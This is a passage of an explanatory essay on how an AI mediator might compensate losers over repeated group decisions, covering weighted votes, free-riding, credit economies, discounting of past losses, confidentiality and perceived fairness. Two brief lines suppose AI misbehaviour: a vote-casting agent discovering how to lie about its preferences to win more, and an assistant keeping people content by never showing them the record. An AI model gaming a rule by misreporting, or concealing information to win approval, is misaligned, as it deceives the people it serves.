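Suppose we measure satisfaction with the weekly call as a share of the best rating a person could have given. There is no gap before the first week, so the London time wins on its average, by 6 to 5. The London colleagues then have a satisfaction of 8/8 and the Sydney colleagues 3/8, so α is 0.625. In week two, the London time scores 0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 3 ≈ 4.1, and the Sydney time scores 0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 8 ≈ 6.9. Sydney wins, and the two times alternate from then on. Each colleague therefore gets an equal number of convenient calls, although their ratings don't count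 equally every week.

This rule responds quickly, but it takes into account only the previous round and only one person. Someone who always comes second from last never gets help, however much they have lost in total. After a very unequal round, one member with unusual tastes can more or less choose for everybody.

Giving more weight to someone who was outvoted may also single that person out. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) suggests ways to explain a choice that depends on the lowest rating. One is to name the member who gave that rating, and another is to say only that the choice avoids misery within the group. The second is more tactful, but the other members can't check it.

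### Pretending to lose

If losing a vote gives people extra weight in later votes, they have a reason to pretend they lost. Suppose all five colleagues support a proposal to cut the weekly call to half an hour. If everyone votes honestly under the 1/(1 + s) rule, all their weights fall to 1/2, and London wins the next vote on the time of the call by 1.5 to 1.

The two Sydney colleagues could instead vote against the shorter call. It still passes by three to two, but only the London colleagues' weights fall. Sydney then wins the next vote by 2 to 1.5, and gets both the shorter call and the time it wants. Pretending to oppose an option that will win anyway is called *free-riding*. If only one Sydney colleague did this, the next vote would be tied at 1.5 each.

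Much of the gain from lying comes from getting a win sooner. After five calls, the Sydney colleagues have two wins whether or not they lied, although over a long series a single lie puts them ahead by an average of 0.6 of a call. They can lie again whenever another popular proposal comes up, but they have to time it well. If they lied just after London had won a call, their votes would outweigh London's by 2 to 1.5, and they would defeat a proposal they wanted.

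*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) proves that voters can benefit from free-riding under every rule in two broad families except the one that simply adds up approvals. One family sets a voter's weight by their number of wins. The other ranks voters by satisfaction and usually gives priority to the less satisfied voters. Voters can't benefit from free-riding when approvals are simply added up because that rule ignores earlier results, which is also why it leaves Sydney outvoted every week.

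The proof for the 1/(1 + s) rule uses only four voters and two decisions. Everyone supports the first proposal. On the second decision, voters 1 and 2 want option B, voters 3 and 4 want option A, and A wins ties. If everyone votes honestly, each voter has a weight of 1/2 at the second decision, so the options tie at 1 and A wins. If voter 1 falsely opposes the first proposal, it still passes three to one, but voter 1 keeps a weight of 1 and B wins the second decision by 1.5 to 1. The same idea works for any rule under which a win eventually reduces a voter's weight.

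Leaving the weights unchanged after unanimous decisions doesn't help, because a false vote makes the decision look contested. Perpetual Consensus is vulnerable too. If the Sydney pair falsely oppose the shorter call in the first week, they win the next vote on the time by 4 to 1. If they had voted honestly, they would have lost it by 3 to 2.

### How risky is it to lie?

Free-riding can backfire when the group makes decisions one at a time. Changing who wins the next decision also changes everyone else's weights, which affects later results. In one example from Lackner and colleagues, the rule picks whichever option does most for the least satisfied voter. A voter who is honest in all five decisions wins three. If she falsely opposes the second, she gains the third but loses the fourth and fifth, ending with two wins.

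To find out how often this happens, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of votes, each with 20 voters and 20 decisions. They placed voters and options at random on a square, and voters approved the options closest to them. They checked every opportunity for one voter to free-ride on one decision. Among the lies that changed the voter's total number of wins, an average of 3.7% reduced it under the 1/(1 + s) rule, compared with 17.2% under a rule that gives strict priority to the least satisfied.

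Lackner and colleagues consider this risk large enough to make free-riding less tempting. That is more convincing when the risk is 17.2% than when it is 3.7%, because at 3.7% more than nineteen out of twenty lies that made a difference helped the liar. They also proved that, for many of these rules, working out whether free-riding will help is NP-hard, even for someone who knows how everyone will vote on every later decision. But with odds like these, a voter could skip the calculation and just lie. The simulations don't cover pairs who lie together, as the Sydney colleagues did, or people who lie repeatedly.

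Embarrassment may be a better deterrent. In a team of five, the others would probably notice if two people who had been complaining about hour-long calls voted to keep them. Software agents that vote for their owners wouldn't be embarrassed, and an agent told to win as many votes as possible might find this trick by itself.

The mediator can also reduce the opportunities for false votes by keeping a narrow record. If it counts only votes about the time of the call, which all affect who gets a free evening, Sydney gains nothing by voting falsely about the call's length. Someone could still pretend that a slot doesn't suit them in the occasional week when it suits all five. The assistant could check that person's calendar, but it would show only whether they were free, not whether they minded the slot.

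## Keeping an account: credits and how long losses count

A mediator can learn more about how much someone minds a call at 9 p.m. if parties earn credits by giving way and use them to take priority. A calendar or a list of who won earlier votes doesn't show this. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) call such a system a *karma economy* and sum up the idea as "If I give in now, I will be rewarded in the future."

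### Three slots and nine credits each

Every party starts with the same number of credits. When two parties want the same thing, each makes a sealed bid of no more than its balance. The higher bidder wins and gives up the credits it bid, which go back to the parties. Nobody can buy credits with money, so a rich party has no advantage over a poor one.

With only two parties, the simplest arrangement is for the winner to give credits to the loser. Suppose P and Q share a machine and start with nine credits each.

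| Slot | Worth to P | Worth to Q | P bids | Q bids | Winner | P's credits afterwards | Q's credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Q | 13 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | P | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | P | 2 | 16 |

Each slot goes to whoever values it more, so P gets 14 points and Q gets 5, a total of 19. If they had taken turns, the total would have been 11 with P going first and 15 with Q going first. Q ends up with fewer points than P, but it has 16 credits to P's 2, so it can outbid P for the next slot it cares about.

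Now suppose P bids 8 for the first slot, which is worth only 1 to it. P wins but has only one credit left. Even if Q bids no more than before, P can't outbid it for either of the other slots and ends up with 1 point instead of 14. P does better to bid low for slots it hardly needs and save its credits for the ones that matter.

The limited balance also discourages exaggeration. If a mediator asked who needed the slot more, both parties would call it urgent. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem about one-off decisions with three or more possible outcomes. If a rule never rewards misreporting and never passes over an outcome that would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it must in effect pick a party at random and do what that party wants. Repeated decisions can avoid this,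 because a party that spends credits to claim urgency now has fewer left to claim it later.

Credits measure what the winner paid, which may differ from what the loser lost. In the third round, Q loses a slot worth 5 to it and receives 7 credits, because P bid 7. The mediator therefore never has to compare how much P and Q mind losing. If P rated everything ten times higher, its nine credits would still buy no more than before. Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, if everyone bids as well as they can, the result maximizes the product of the parties' long-run benefits, which is in effect Nash's rule applied to the whole series. The drawback is that someone who suffers more than the others from late evenings gets no extra credits for it.

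They also discuss whether to run one karma economy for several resources or a separate one for each. With a single account, a housemate could give up the car and use the credits to get a say in the holiday. The housemates' bids would then determine how much car use makes up for a lost vote on the holiday. Briffault doubted that any neutral procedure could make that kind of comparison for a legislature. But a housemate could spend all their credits on the holiday and have none left for heating in January, so a mediator should keep necessities out of the bidding.

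### What 400 people did with their credits

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) describe a similar system that American food banks already use. The food banks bid "shares" for donated food, and at the end of each day the shares that the winners spent go back to all the food banks. Participation rose, and donations moved more freely.

To see how untrained people would manage, the researchers recruited 400 participants online and put them in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, a computer paired people at random and told each of them privately how many points a win would bring. In half of the groups, a win brought either 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the others, it brought 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. People in some groups could bid any part of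 their balance, and the rest could bid only half of it or nothing. The credits that winners spent went back to the whole group in equal shares, and participants who scored more points earned more money.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more than they would have on average if every contest had been settled by a coin toss. The median gain was about 5% in the groups where urgent rounds were common and 9% where they were rare but worth more. Restricting the bids made no clear difference. These gains are modest, since always giving the win to whoever needed it more would have raised scores by about a third where urgent rounds were common and about a half where they were rare. A typical group achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. The most common mistake was to bid too much in rounds worth only 1 point. Most of those who scored below what they could expect from coin tosses had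 bid too little in urgent rounds.

To judge fairness, Elokda and colleagues ranked the participants by how much they had gained, divided them into tenths, and compared each tenth with the same tenth in simulated coin tosses. Nine of the ten groups did better than under coin tosses, and eight did better than under simple turn-taking.

The lowest tenth did worse than they would have under coin tosses. Many of them were among the 23 people who had stopped responding, and the computer then bid zero for those people in every round. Without those 23, the lowest tenth did about as well as under coin tosses. Other people near the bottom bid about the same whether or not a round was urgent.

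Researchers can reasonably exclude people who stop taking part in an experiment, but a mediator can't exclude a colleague who is too busy to think about credits. That colleague would keep losing contests until their balance reached its cap, and then earn nothing more for giving way. The mediator could bid on behalf of people who don't respond, much as the artificial delegates vote on behalf of absent members.

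The weekly call needs a different version, because everyone has to accept the same slot. Economists have studied *storable votes*, where voters can save their votes for the decisions that matter most to them. The two Sydney colleagues could save up for several weeks and outvote London when an evening call would be especially inconvenient. They would still hold only two-fifths of the votes, so this wouldn't give them half of the calls.

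### Credit for lending

Users of a shared computing pool can earn credits without bidding, by lending capacity they don't need. In the three-user pool described at the start, a memoryless rule left users 1 and 2 with four units each and user 3, who had lent two units, with one. *Credit Fairness* proposes a rule called LendRecoup, which adds a credit for each unit a user lends and subtracts one for each unit borrowed. After two rounds, user 3 has two credits and the others owe one each. In the third round, user 3 gets its own unit plus one from each of the others, who are repaying what they borrowed, so everyone finishes with three units.

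The paper calls a rule *credit fair* if someone could keep a ledger for it that starts every balance at zero and meets five conditions.

1. A user who gets less than it contributes in a round never loses credits, and gains at most the difference. A user who gets more never gains credits, and loses at most the difference.
2. If the other users together get more than they contributed, a user gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
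3. The total number of credits never grows.
4. A user with no debt can always have as much as it contributes. A user in debt can have that amount minus the debt.
5. Nobody gets more than their contribution adjusted for credits while somebody who wants more gets less than theirs.

This is closer to repaying a loan than to compensating a loser. User 3 wanted nothing in the first two rounds and so lost nothing by lending, but the others benefited and now owe User 3 something. A rule that always helps whoever has received least can't distinguish a user who lent capacity from one who didn't want much.

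The difference mattered in simulations of 50 users over 500 rounds, with demands taken from a Google computing cluster's records. One of the four rules is also called Karma, although it involves no bidding. All four used the same share of the pool.

| Rule | Who gets priority | Users worse off than without sharing | Worst-off user's total relative to the best-off's, adjusted for contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
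| Memoryless | Whoever has least this round | 0% | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max–min | Whoever has received least so far | 35.8% | 0.40 |
| Karma | The same, after guaranteeing half of each contribution | 36.5% | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | Lenders, up to the amount they lent | 0% | 0.26 |

By this measure, the two rules that favoured low totals produced the most even results. But under these rules, more than a third of users did worse than if they had not shared their machines, though even the worst-affected user typically lost only about 4%. A credit-fair rule that never leaves capacity idle when someone wants it can't make anyone worse off than they would be without sharing.

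It can, however, reward lying. *Credit Fairness* proves that no rule can at the same time be credit fair, avoid waste, ignore users' names, and never reward a false report. In the example behind the proof, a user who wants one unit in the first round claims to want none. The user misses that unit, but the credit brings half a unit more in the second round and one more in the fifth, for a total of 4.5 units instead of 4.

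If every user keeps its own capacity, a pool can be credit fair and never reward lying, but some capacity sits idle. The memoryless rule avoids waste and never rewards lying, but it isn't credit fair. LendRecoup is credit fair and avoids waste. Lying under LendRecoup never helps a user in the same round, so the user has to predict later demand to gain from it.

### When AI agents share a processor

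Counting units works less well when AI agents share the processors that run a language model, because one agent may need a few seconds of work and another several hours. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure fairness in time instead. Their score takes the processing time an agent would have received if all active agents had shared equally, and divides it by the time the agent's completed work would have taken if it had run alone.

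Suppose two agents share one processor, each entitled to half of its time, and one agent has a task that would take ten minutes alone. If the task takes 20 minutes, the agent received the ten minutes of processing it was entitled to, so its score is 1, a fair share. If the task takes 30 minutes, the agent was entitled to 15 minutes but received only ten, so its score is 1.5 and it has fallen behind. With four agents sharing equally, a task that takes 40 minutes also scores 1, because the agent still received its fair share of a busier processor.

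Lee and colleagues built a system called Duru that updates these scores as the agents work and gives priority to the one furthest behind. It counts an agent and any helpers it starts as one party, so an agent can't get a larger share by starting more helpers. In tests, Duru reduced the 99th-percentile score, which describes the worst-treated agents, by an average of 44.4%. It handled 91.8% to 127.4% as much work as the best existing systems.

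An average score could have hidden the problem. In one test, keeping an agent's data in memory between its requests improved the median score from 1.4 to 1.0. But other agents waited longer for that memory, and the 99th percentile worsened from 6.6 to 10.7.

Duru's score covers a single task. Someone whose agent waits for an hour on Monday has no priority when they send another on Tuesday.

### When the mediator checks the totals

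If two people take turns getting a single doughnut, a mediator has to remember who had the last one, because nothing about the people or the doughnut shows it. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of fairness *non-Markovian*, which means that the present situation doesn't contain enough information to judge it. The paper mentions COVAX, which distributed Covid vaccines among countries and took its earlier deliveries into account when it allocated new ones.

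A mediator that remembers past outcomes still has to decide when the parties' totals should be equal. Suppose countries A and B are to receive 80,000 vaccines over four months. Under one plan, A gets 20,000 a month for the first two months and B gets 20,000 a month for the last two. Under another, each gets 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country a total of 40,000, but under the first, A is 40,000 ahead after two months, when the vaccines may matter most. Alamdari and colleagues define four versions of fairness over time.

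| Version | When the mediator judges fairness |
|---|---|
| Long-term | Only at the end |
| Periodic | At fixed intervals, such as every month |
| Anytime | After every decision |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds, such as after every million vaccines |

Strict equality at every moment is impossible for the weekly call, because somebody has to take the first late one. But if the two times alternate, the totals are equal every two weeks. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) explains that fairness over a long period doesn't guarantee fairness over the shorter periods within it, or vice versa.

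Averaging the gaps from repeated checks wouldn't distinguish taking turns from one party always losing, which is also the problem with moment-by-moment equality. Alamdari and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a separate running total for each party of how far it has been above or below the average.

They also prove that a fixed-size memory isn't enough if the measure of how well each party is doing can take an unlimited number of values, as a running total can. But a mediator often doesn't need the full totals. One version they tested subtracts the lowest total from everyone's, so totals of 8, 9 and 9 become 0, 1 and 1. An assistant that alternates the weekly call only has to remember which office had the last one.

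### Letting old losses fade

Another way to keep the record small is to let it shrink. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply each party's recorded total by a past discount, γ, before they add the latest result:

new total = γ × old total + latest result.

If γ is 0, only the current round counts, and if γ is 1, every past round counts in full. With γ at 0.8, a loss of 8 counts as 8 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 2.6 after five rounds. If γ is below 1, the recorded total can never exceed the largest possible result of one round divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.8, the record of someone who loses 5 points every round levels off at 25, however long the losses continue.

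Suppose the assistant has held ten calls at the London time and then starts choosing whichever slot brings the discounted totals closest to equal. The value of γ determines how many calls in a row it then holds at the Sydney time.

| γ | Rounds until a loss counts half | Recorded gap after ten weeks | Calls in a row at the Sydney time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 22.3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 32.6 | 5 |
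| 0.95 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 7 |
| 1 | Never | 50 | 10 |

If the assistant had used this rule from the first week, the calls would have alternated from week two for any γ above 0. So how fast losses fade matters mainly when compensation comes late.

Computing clusters already give less weight to older use. Under the default settings in SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, which is part of the scheduling program Slurm, a group's recorded use halves every seven days, and groups that have used less than their share go first. If a group uses 800 processor hours this week, they count as 400 next week and 200 the week after. Administrators can instead turn off the halving and clear the record every month, but then a group that takes far too much on the 30th has no use counted against it on the 1st. Bennett (2020), in *Multifactor priority configuration*, suggested choosing the half-life to suit the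 longest job. If jobs can run for 14 days, their use should affect priority for about that long.

### Can a mediator learn to be fair without forgetting?

Kumar and Yeoh argue that some forgetting is necessary when a program learns fair decisions by trial and error. In their experiment, ten parties competed for two items at every step. Two of the parties always valued the items highly, so a program that considered only the present would keep favouring them. Each version of the program trained for a million steps, divided into episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps.

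The version with full memory learned to share fairly when episodes lasted up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than the version with no memory, because the totals had grown too large for it to learn well from them. Versions that discounted the past still learned. The best discount factor, γ, depended on the goal. The program needed a γ of only 0.9 when it maximised the product of everyone's totals, but 0.99 when only the worst-off party counted.

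This is good evidence against feeding ever-growing totals to a program that learns this way, but a much weaker argument for forgetting in general. A scheduler that follows a written rule, such as giving the next slot to whoever has had the fewest, works just as well with large totals as with small ones. A learning program could instead use the gaps between the totals, which stay small if it keeps the parties close together.

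### Forgiving on someone else's behalf

Kumar and Yeoh also point to research in which people became more willing to forgive wrongs as time passed. But whether to forgive London for last winter's calls is the Sydney colleague's decision, and an assistant that forgets those calls makes it for her.

There are better reasons to give old losses less weight. People's circumstances change, and after a few years nobody may be able to check an old entry. Discounting also shortens the time a newcomer with a total of zero gets priority, as Kumar and Yeoh show. However, it also reduces the weight of losses borne by people who were there all along, which the earlier remedy for Mei avoids.

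Fading is hardest on someone who suffers one large loss and has to wait for compensation. Suppose two sisters share a holiday cottage, and a mediator allots the weekends. An ordinary weekend is worth 5 points to each sister. One sister gives up a fortnight in August that is worth 40 to her, and then work keeps her away for ten weeks. With γ at 0.8, the mediator now counts her loss as 4.3, less than a single ordinary weekend. Fading also gives the other sister a reason to put off compensation for as long as she can.

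The mediator could prevent this by applying the discount only in rounds when it could have compensated her. Her loss would then still count as 40 when she came back. The mediator could also exempt large losses from fading until it has made up for them. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* offers a less drastic option. It keeps an old event on record as long as the event changes the measure of fairness by more than a set amount, so large losses should stay on record longer than small ones.

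A steady loser has the opposite problem. After ten weeks, the recorded gap between London and Sydney is already 22.3 out of a maximum of 25, so another two years of late calls would add less than 3 points. If a mediator discounts the past, it should also keep a simple count of each party's losses, so that somebody notices when the same people keep losing.

### Secrets in the record

Everyone on the weekly call knows who stayed up late, so a record of it reveals nothing new. But in a dispute, a mediator often meets each side in private. Under the Law Council of Australia's *Guidelines for Parties Engaged in Mediation* (2025), a mediator may not disclose these discussions without permission unless the law requires it. Kim's *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement, mediation* describes the assumption that the private room "remains a vault".

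A mediator that compensates could break this confidence without repeating what it was told. Suppose a landlord says in private that she would accept £400 for a damaged carpet, and the tenant, who doesn't know this, agrees to pay £700. The mediator knows she got £300 more than she needed. If it favours the tenant in their next dispute for that reason, it uses her honesty against her. If the tenant asks why, the mediator must either reveal what she said or refuse to explain. Next time, the landlord will probably claim that £700 is the least she can accept.

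This conflicts with the earlier answer to the charge of favouritism, which was to announce a rule that the parties can check, because they can't check a record that contains each other's secrets. A mediator that compensates should therefore count only what both sides already know, such as who had which slot, even though this gives it less information about how much each of them minded. Credits are a reasonable compromise. Participants in the karma experiment saw what their opponent had bid, but never learned how much the round was worth to that person.

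A record may also reach people outside the mediation. In *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?*, Kelly (2026) asks whether mediation law protects a timeline that an AI tool made using a mediator's confidential notes. He thinks the answer is clear for non-criminal cases in California's courts but much less clear in most other states and in federal court. In its *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), the Family Mediation Council tells British mediators to get their clients' consent before using such tools or storing client data. It also asks them to consider whether a tool could make them appear partial.

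Present AI systems are not reliable enough to guard these secrets in a general memory. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants that share one memory among several people, checking whether they gave useful answers, kept information from people who shouldn't see it, and deleted it on request. No method did well on all three. *AIM* (2026) proposes having a language model label each memory as private or shared so users don't have to. In a mediation, though, one wrong label could lead the AI to reveal in the next joint session what a party confessed in a private meeting. It would be safer to keep the account of gains and losses in a separate table that contains only numbers.

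Deleting records is awkward even when they are only a table of numbers, because one party's gain is often another's loss. If the London colleagues could delete their ten wins, Sydney's ten losses would disappear too. The assistant could instead delete the dates and votes and keep only the balance, which shows that Sydney has had ten fewer convenient calls. It can delete the balance too once the five colleagues no longer share a call.

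## How people judge a mediator's fairness over time

A mediator can keep an accurate record of who lost, apply a sensible rule to it, and still seem unfair to the parties. *Perceived fairness* is how fair people think a decision is, and researchers usually measure it by asking them to rate it. Whether the decision is actually fair depends on the parties' claims, not on anyone's opinion. Elokda and colleagues, for example, judged the fairness of their karma experiment from the participants' scores rather than their opinions.

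A mediator needs to be seen as fair because the parties can often reject its proposals, stop using it or give it false information. If the London colleagues think the assistant has taken Sydney's side, they may arrange their own call. A mediator also needs to actually be fair, because people's opinions are an unreliable guide to fairness. Many participants in the lottery experiment undid the equal chances they had just created, and many in the token experiments evened out tokens instead of pay. A party may also be content only because it doesn't know how often it has lost. An assistant that aimed only for good ratings could keep the Sydney colleagues happy by never showing them the record.

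### Telling people who lost last time

The closest evidence on compensation comes from research on systems that make recommendations to groups. In *Social Choice-based Explanations* (2020), Tran, Atas and colleagues asked 135 staff and students at universities in Austria and Vietnam about four imaginary friends who choose a restaurant together every month. The friends had rated three restaurants from 1 to 5.

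| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Each participant read six recommendations, one for each of six rules, each with an explanation. Some explanations described only the rule (for example, that the restaurant had the highest total rating). Others also named the friends who had done badly in recent decisions. The rest included a promise that whoever was losing out this time would have priority next time. Participants acted as outside consultants and rated how much each explanation convinced them that the recommendation was fair.

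For five of the rules, Tran and colleagues could compare the bare explanation with the one that named earlier losers. They pooled the ratings of both versions and ranked them from lowest to highest, so a higher average rank means people found that version fairer. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if naming the losers had no effect.

| Rule | Restaurant it picks | Average rank, rule only | Average rank, earlier losers named | p-value |
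|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | B | 51.0 | 43.1 | 0.143 |
| Approval voting | B | 51.4 | 43.6 | 0.155 |
| Majority | B | 47.7 | 46.4 | 0.810 |
| Least misery | A | 46.0 | 48.0 | 0.713 |
| Most pleasure | C | 40.8 | 54.2 | 0.013 |

Telling people who had lost out earlier clearly helped only under the most-pleasure rule, which picks the restaurant that Alex loves and the other three hate. That choice looks like favouritism by itself, but it makes more sense once people learn that Alex did badly in the last three decisions. A restaurant that three of the four friends like doesn't need that justification, and for restaurant B the extra information was an odd claim that those three had lost out earlier.

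The weekly call has the same structure. The assistant can justify the London time by a vote of three to two, but it can justify the Sydney time only by what happened in earlier weeks, so it has most to gain from mentioning those weeks when it picks Sydney.

The result is fairly weak, though. Tran and colleagues compared each bare explanation with two longer ones, so they required a p-value below 0.025. But they did this for five rules, and correcting for all ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.005, which the result's p-value of 0.013 doesn't meet. Each person also rated six explanations in a row, so one rating may have influenced the next. An earlier conference paper, *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems* (Tran, Atas and colleagues, 2019), reports that mentioning members' satisfaction with previous decisions improves perceived fairness, without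 limiting this to one rule, but the later figures support it for only one.

Naming losers may also do some harm. Under the adding-up rule, it lowered participants' ratings of how much the explanation would help the friends agree (p = 0.015). The evidence for this harm is about as strong as the evidence for the benefit under most pleasure, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other. Participants may have thought that reminding the friends of past defeats would restart their arguments.

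Promising priority next time did not detectably change perceived fairness under any of the five rules. Among the explanations that included a promise, one said that the friends would take turns, starting with the person whose favourite had just won. Participants found it much less fair than the explanations for adding up, approval voting, majority and least misery. Participants may have been right to be unimpressed by the promise, since its value depends on how likely someone is to keep it, and an outsider can't judge that from one sentence. The Sydney colleagues could judge it much better after seeing the assistant keep its word for a few weeks.

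### Explaining the rule

Every recommendation in that experiment came with an explanation, so a low rating could reflect a dislike of either the rule or the words used to describe it. In *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023) separated the two by giving some people no explanation. They also asked whether the recommendation was fair, rather than whether the explanation was convincing.

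In the first experiment, each of 399 people saw one recommendation for Alex and his friends, with no explanation, a short explanation or a detailed one. The explanations had no detectable effect on perceived fairness (p = 0.71). Participants knew that the friends met every month but learned nothing about the earlier dinners, so the experiment tested how they judged a single decision.

The second experiment came closer to testing repeated decisions. Its 288 participants judged recommendations for groups of five friends with ten restaurants to choose from. Each group had already followed the same rule three times, and participants saw the group's earlier restaurants before judging the fourth choice. Half of the participants read a short explanation of the rule, which again had no detectable effect (p = 0.60).

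This doesn't contradict the finding about Alex, because Barile and colleagues tested different explanations. Theirs described how the rule worked, and one identified whose turn it was, but none identified who had done badly at the earlier dinners. Participants could have worked that out by looking up the three restaurants in a table of fifty ratings, but few people would do that for 70 pence. Participants also gave their opinion only once per group, so the experiment can't show how opinions change over a series of dinners.

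The rule mattered much more than the explanation. Across all groups, people rated turn-taking as fairer than approval voting, least misery and most pleasure. In groups with two opposing camps, which most resemble London and Sydney, turn-taking and majority choice did best, while adding up the ratings did worse. Barile and colleagues suggest that turn-taking and majority choice both satisfied one camp and then the other over several dinners.

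Majority choice would probably look worse for the weekly call than for the dinners, because the three London colleagues can choose the same slot every week. The hypothetical friends had agreed not to return to a restaurant for the next four dinners, so even a solid majority couldn't have its favourite every time.

A person might also understand a rule better without thinking it any fairer. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested understanding directly. Their 271 participants saw groups in which four friends had similar tastes and a fifth did not, along with the restaurants each group had already visited. Participants received no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or that sentence with a bar chart. They then had to predict the next recommendation, spot wrong recommendations, and work out what change in the ratings would alter the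 result.

Participants got 72% of these tasks right on average, and neither kind of explanation made a detectable difference. They did worst at working out what would change a result, which is often what a losing party most wants to know. They got between 52% and 54% of those tasks right with either explanation. A Sydney colleague, for example, cares more about what would get her a morning call than about how the assistant adds up weights.

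Waterschoot and Tintarev suggest that seeing the ratings and the earlier choices already gave people enough information. That would favour a mediator that shows its record over one that describes its method. However, every participant saw the earlier choices, so we can't tell from the experiment how much seeing them helped. The rule itself did make a difference, since people did better on the tasks when the rule was least misery than when it was approval voting. This is a modest reason to prefer a simple rule, such as alternating the calls, to one that needs a lot of arithmetic.

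### A robot that helps one player more

Researchers have to ask for people's opinions more than once to see how they change while someone is losing out. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a version of the video game Space Invaders, in which players shoot alien spaceships. Each of 40 people played three two-minute rounds against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, could shoot aliens on either player's side of the screen, adding to that player's score. Participants earned an extra dollar for each round they won.

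Nao helped both players equally in the first round. In each of the other two, it helped only one player for one minute and both equally for the other minute. The one-sided minute came first in one round and second in the other. Nao favoured the participant in half of the sessions and Shutter in the rest. After each round, participants watched a recording that paused near the beginning, middle and end. At each pause, they rated from 1 to 5 how fair Nao's support for them had been so far. They then rated the round as a whole.

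| When Nao favoured one player | Beginning | Middle | End | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

The round with equal help scored 3.48 as a whole. People therefore strongly disliked the one-sided help, and about equally whether it came early or late. We would expect this if they judged the whole round, as they should under premise 3. But they had just watched a recording, which would have refreshed their memory of the first minute. The equal round also always came first, so part of the drop may be due to tiredness or to contrast with what came before. These effects can't explain the whole drop, because the ratings within each round fell during the minute when Nao was favouring someone.

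When the one-sided help came first, the return to equal help raised the rating only from 1.92 to 2.22, which could easily be chance. *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a failure to recover. (The first of its two studies has the same number of participants and almost identical averages, so it appears to be the same experiment and not a second confirmation.)

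Nao stopped favouring one player but never compensated the other. To even out its help over the round, it would have had to help only the neglected player in the second minute. An assistant that began to alternate the calls after ten London weeks would also leave Sydney uncompensated for those weeks. The experiment suggests that people don't quickly forget unequal treatment after it ends. It can't show whether compensation would have restored Nao's reputation or seemed like another injustice.

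The people Nao favoured didn't rate it much higher. Over all three rounds, they gave it an average of 2.45, compared with 1.96 from those who saw Shutter favoured, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). So the London colleagues might admit that a run of ten London calls is unfair, especially if the assistant shows them the run plainly. But giving up a morning call is a bigger sacrifice than giving a robot a low rating. Favoured participants were also more likely to treat the matter as morally neutral. When Claure and colleagues asked whether Nao had various moral qualities, such as those that might make it trustworthy, the favoured participants answered "does not apply" about 50% of the time and the others about 33%.

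### Helping whoever is behind

For the second study in the 2026 paper, Claure and colleagues recruited 36 pairs who played side by side for three minutes. Anyone who reached 1,350 points earned two dollars, so both players could earn it. This time Shutter was the helper, and it followed one of four policies. Two of them were to alternate between the players every 15 seconds and to help whoever was at least 50 points behind. The other two each favored a particular player, whom Shutter helped for 50 seconds of every minute. Shutter announced its policy at the start and gave a reason whenever it switched players.

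Of the policies in these experiments, helping whoever is behind came closest to real compensation, but the published averages combine it with alternation under the label "unbiased". On average, participants rated these two policies together 3.71 out of 5 for fairness and the one-sided policies 2.87.

The combined figure of 3.71 still gives a rough idea of how people judged helping the weaker player. Suppose the two unbiased policies, alternation and helping the weaker player, contributed equally to it. If people had disliked helping the weaker player as much as favouritism, at 2.87, alternation would have needed an average of 4.55. Equal help scored only 3.48 in the earlier experiment. The two games differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people didn't see helping the weaker player as just another form of bias. Claure and colleagues have published their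 data, so other researchers could check this directly.

Even a good score for this policy would not be enough to justify compensation. A player can fall 50 points behind by aiming badly, and Shutter would help her whether or not it had treated her unfairly. Shutter was doing what the assistant would do if it always favoured whoever had the lowest total, even a newcomer like Mei with zero.

The study also offers some support for announcing a rule in advance. Before the shared game, each participant practised with Shutter and then predicted how it would behave. At the end, people who had expected an unbiased policy rated a one-sided policy at 2.11 and an unbiased one at 3.85. Among those who had expected bias, the ratings were 2.66 and 3.43, a difference that could be due to chance. If the London colleagues expect the vote to decide every call, the first Sydney call may seem like a breach of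 the rules. It should come as less of a shock if they have known since week one that a gap of 10 points would give Sydney the next call.

This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that set people's expectations, because participants formed their own. Only 6% of those who practised with a robot that favoured them expected it to do so again. A mediator could also use the finding to avoid complaints by teaching people to expect little from it, but that wouldn't improve anyone's outcome.

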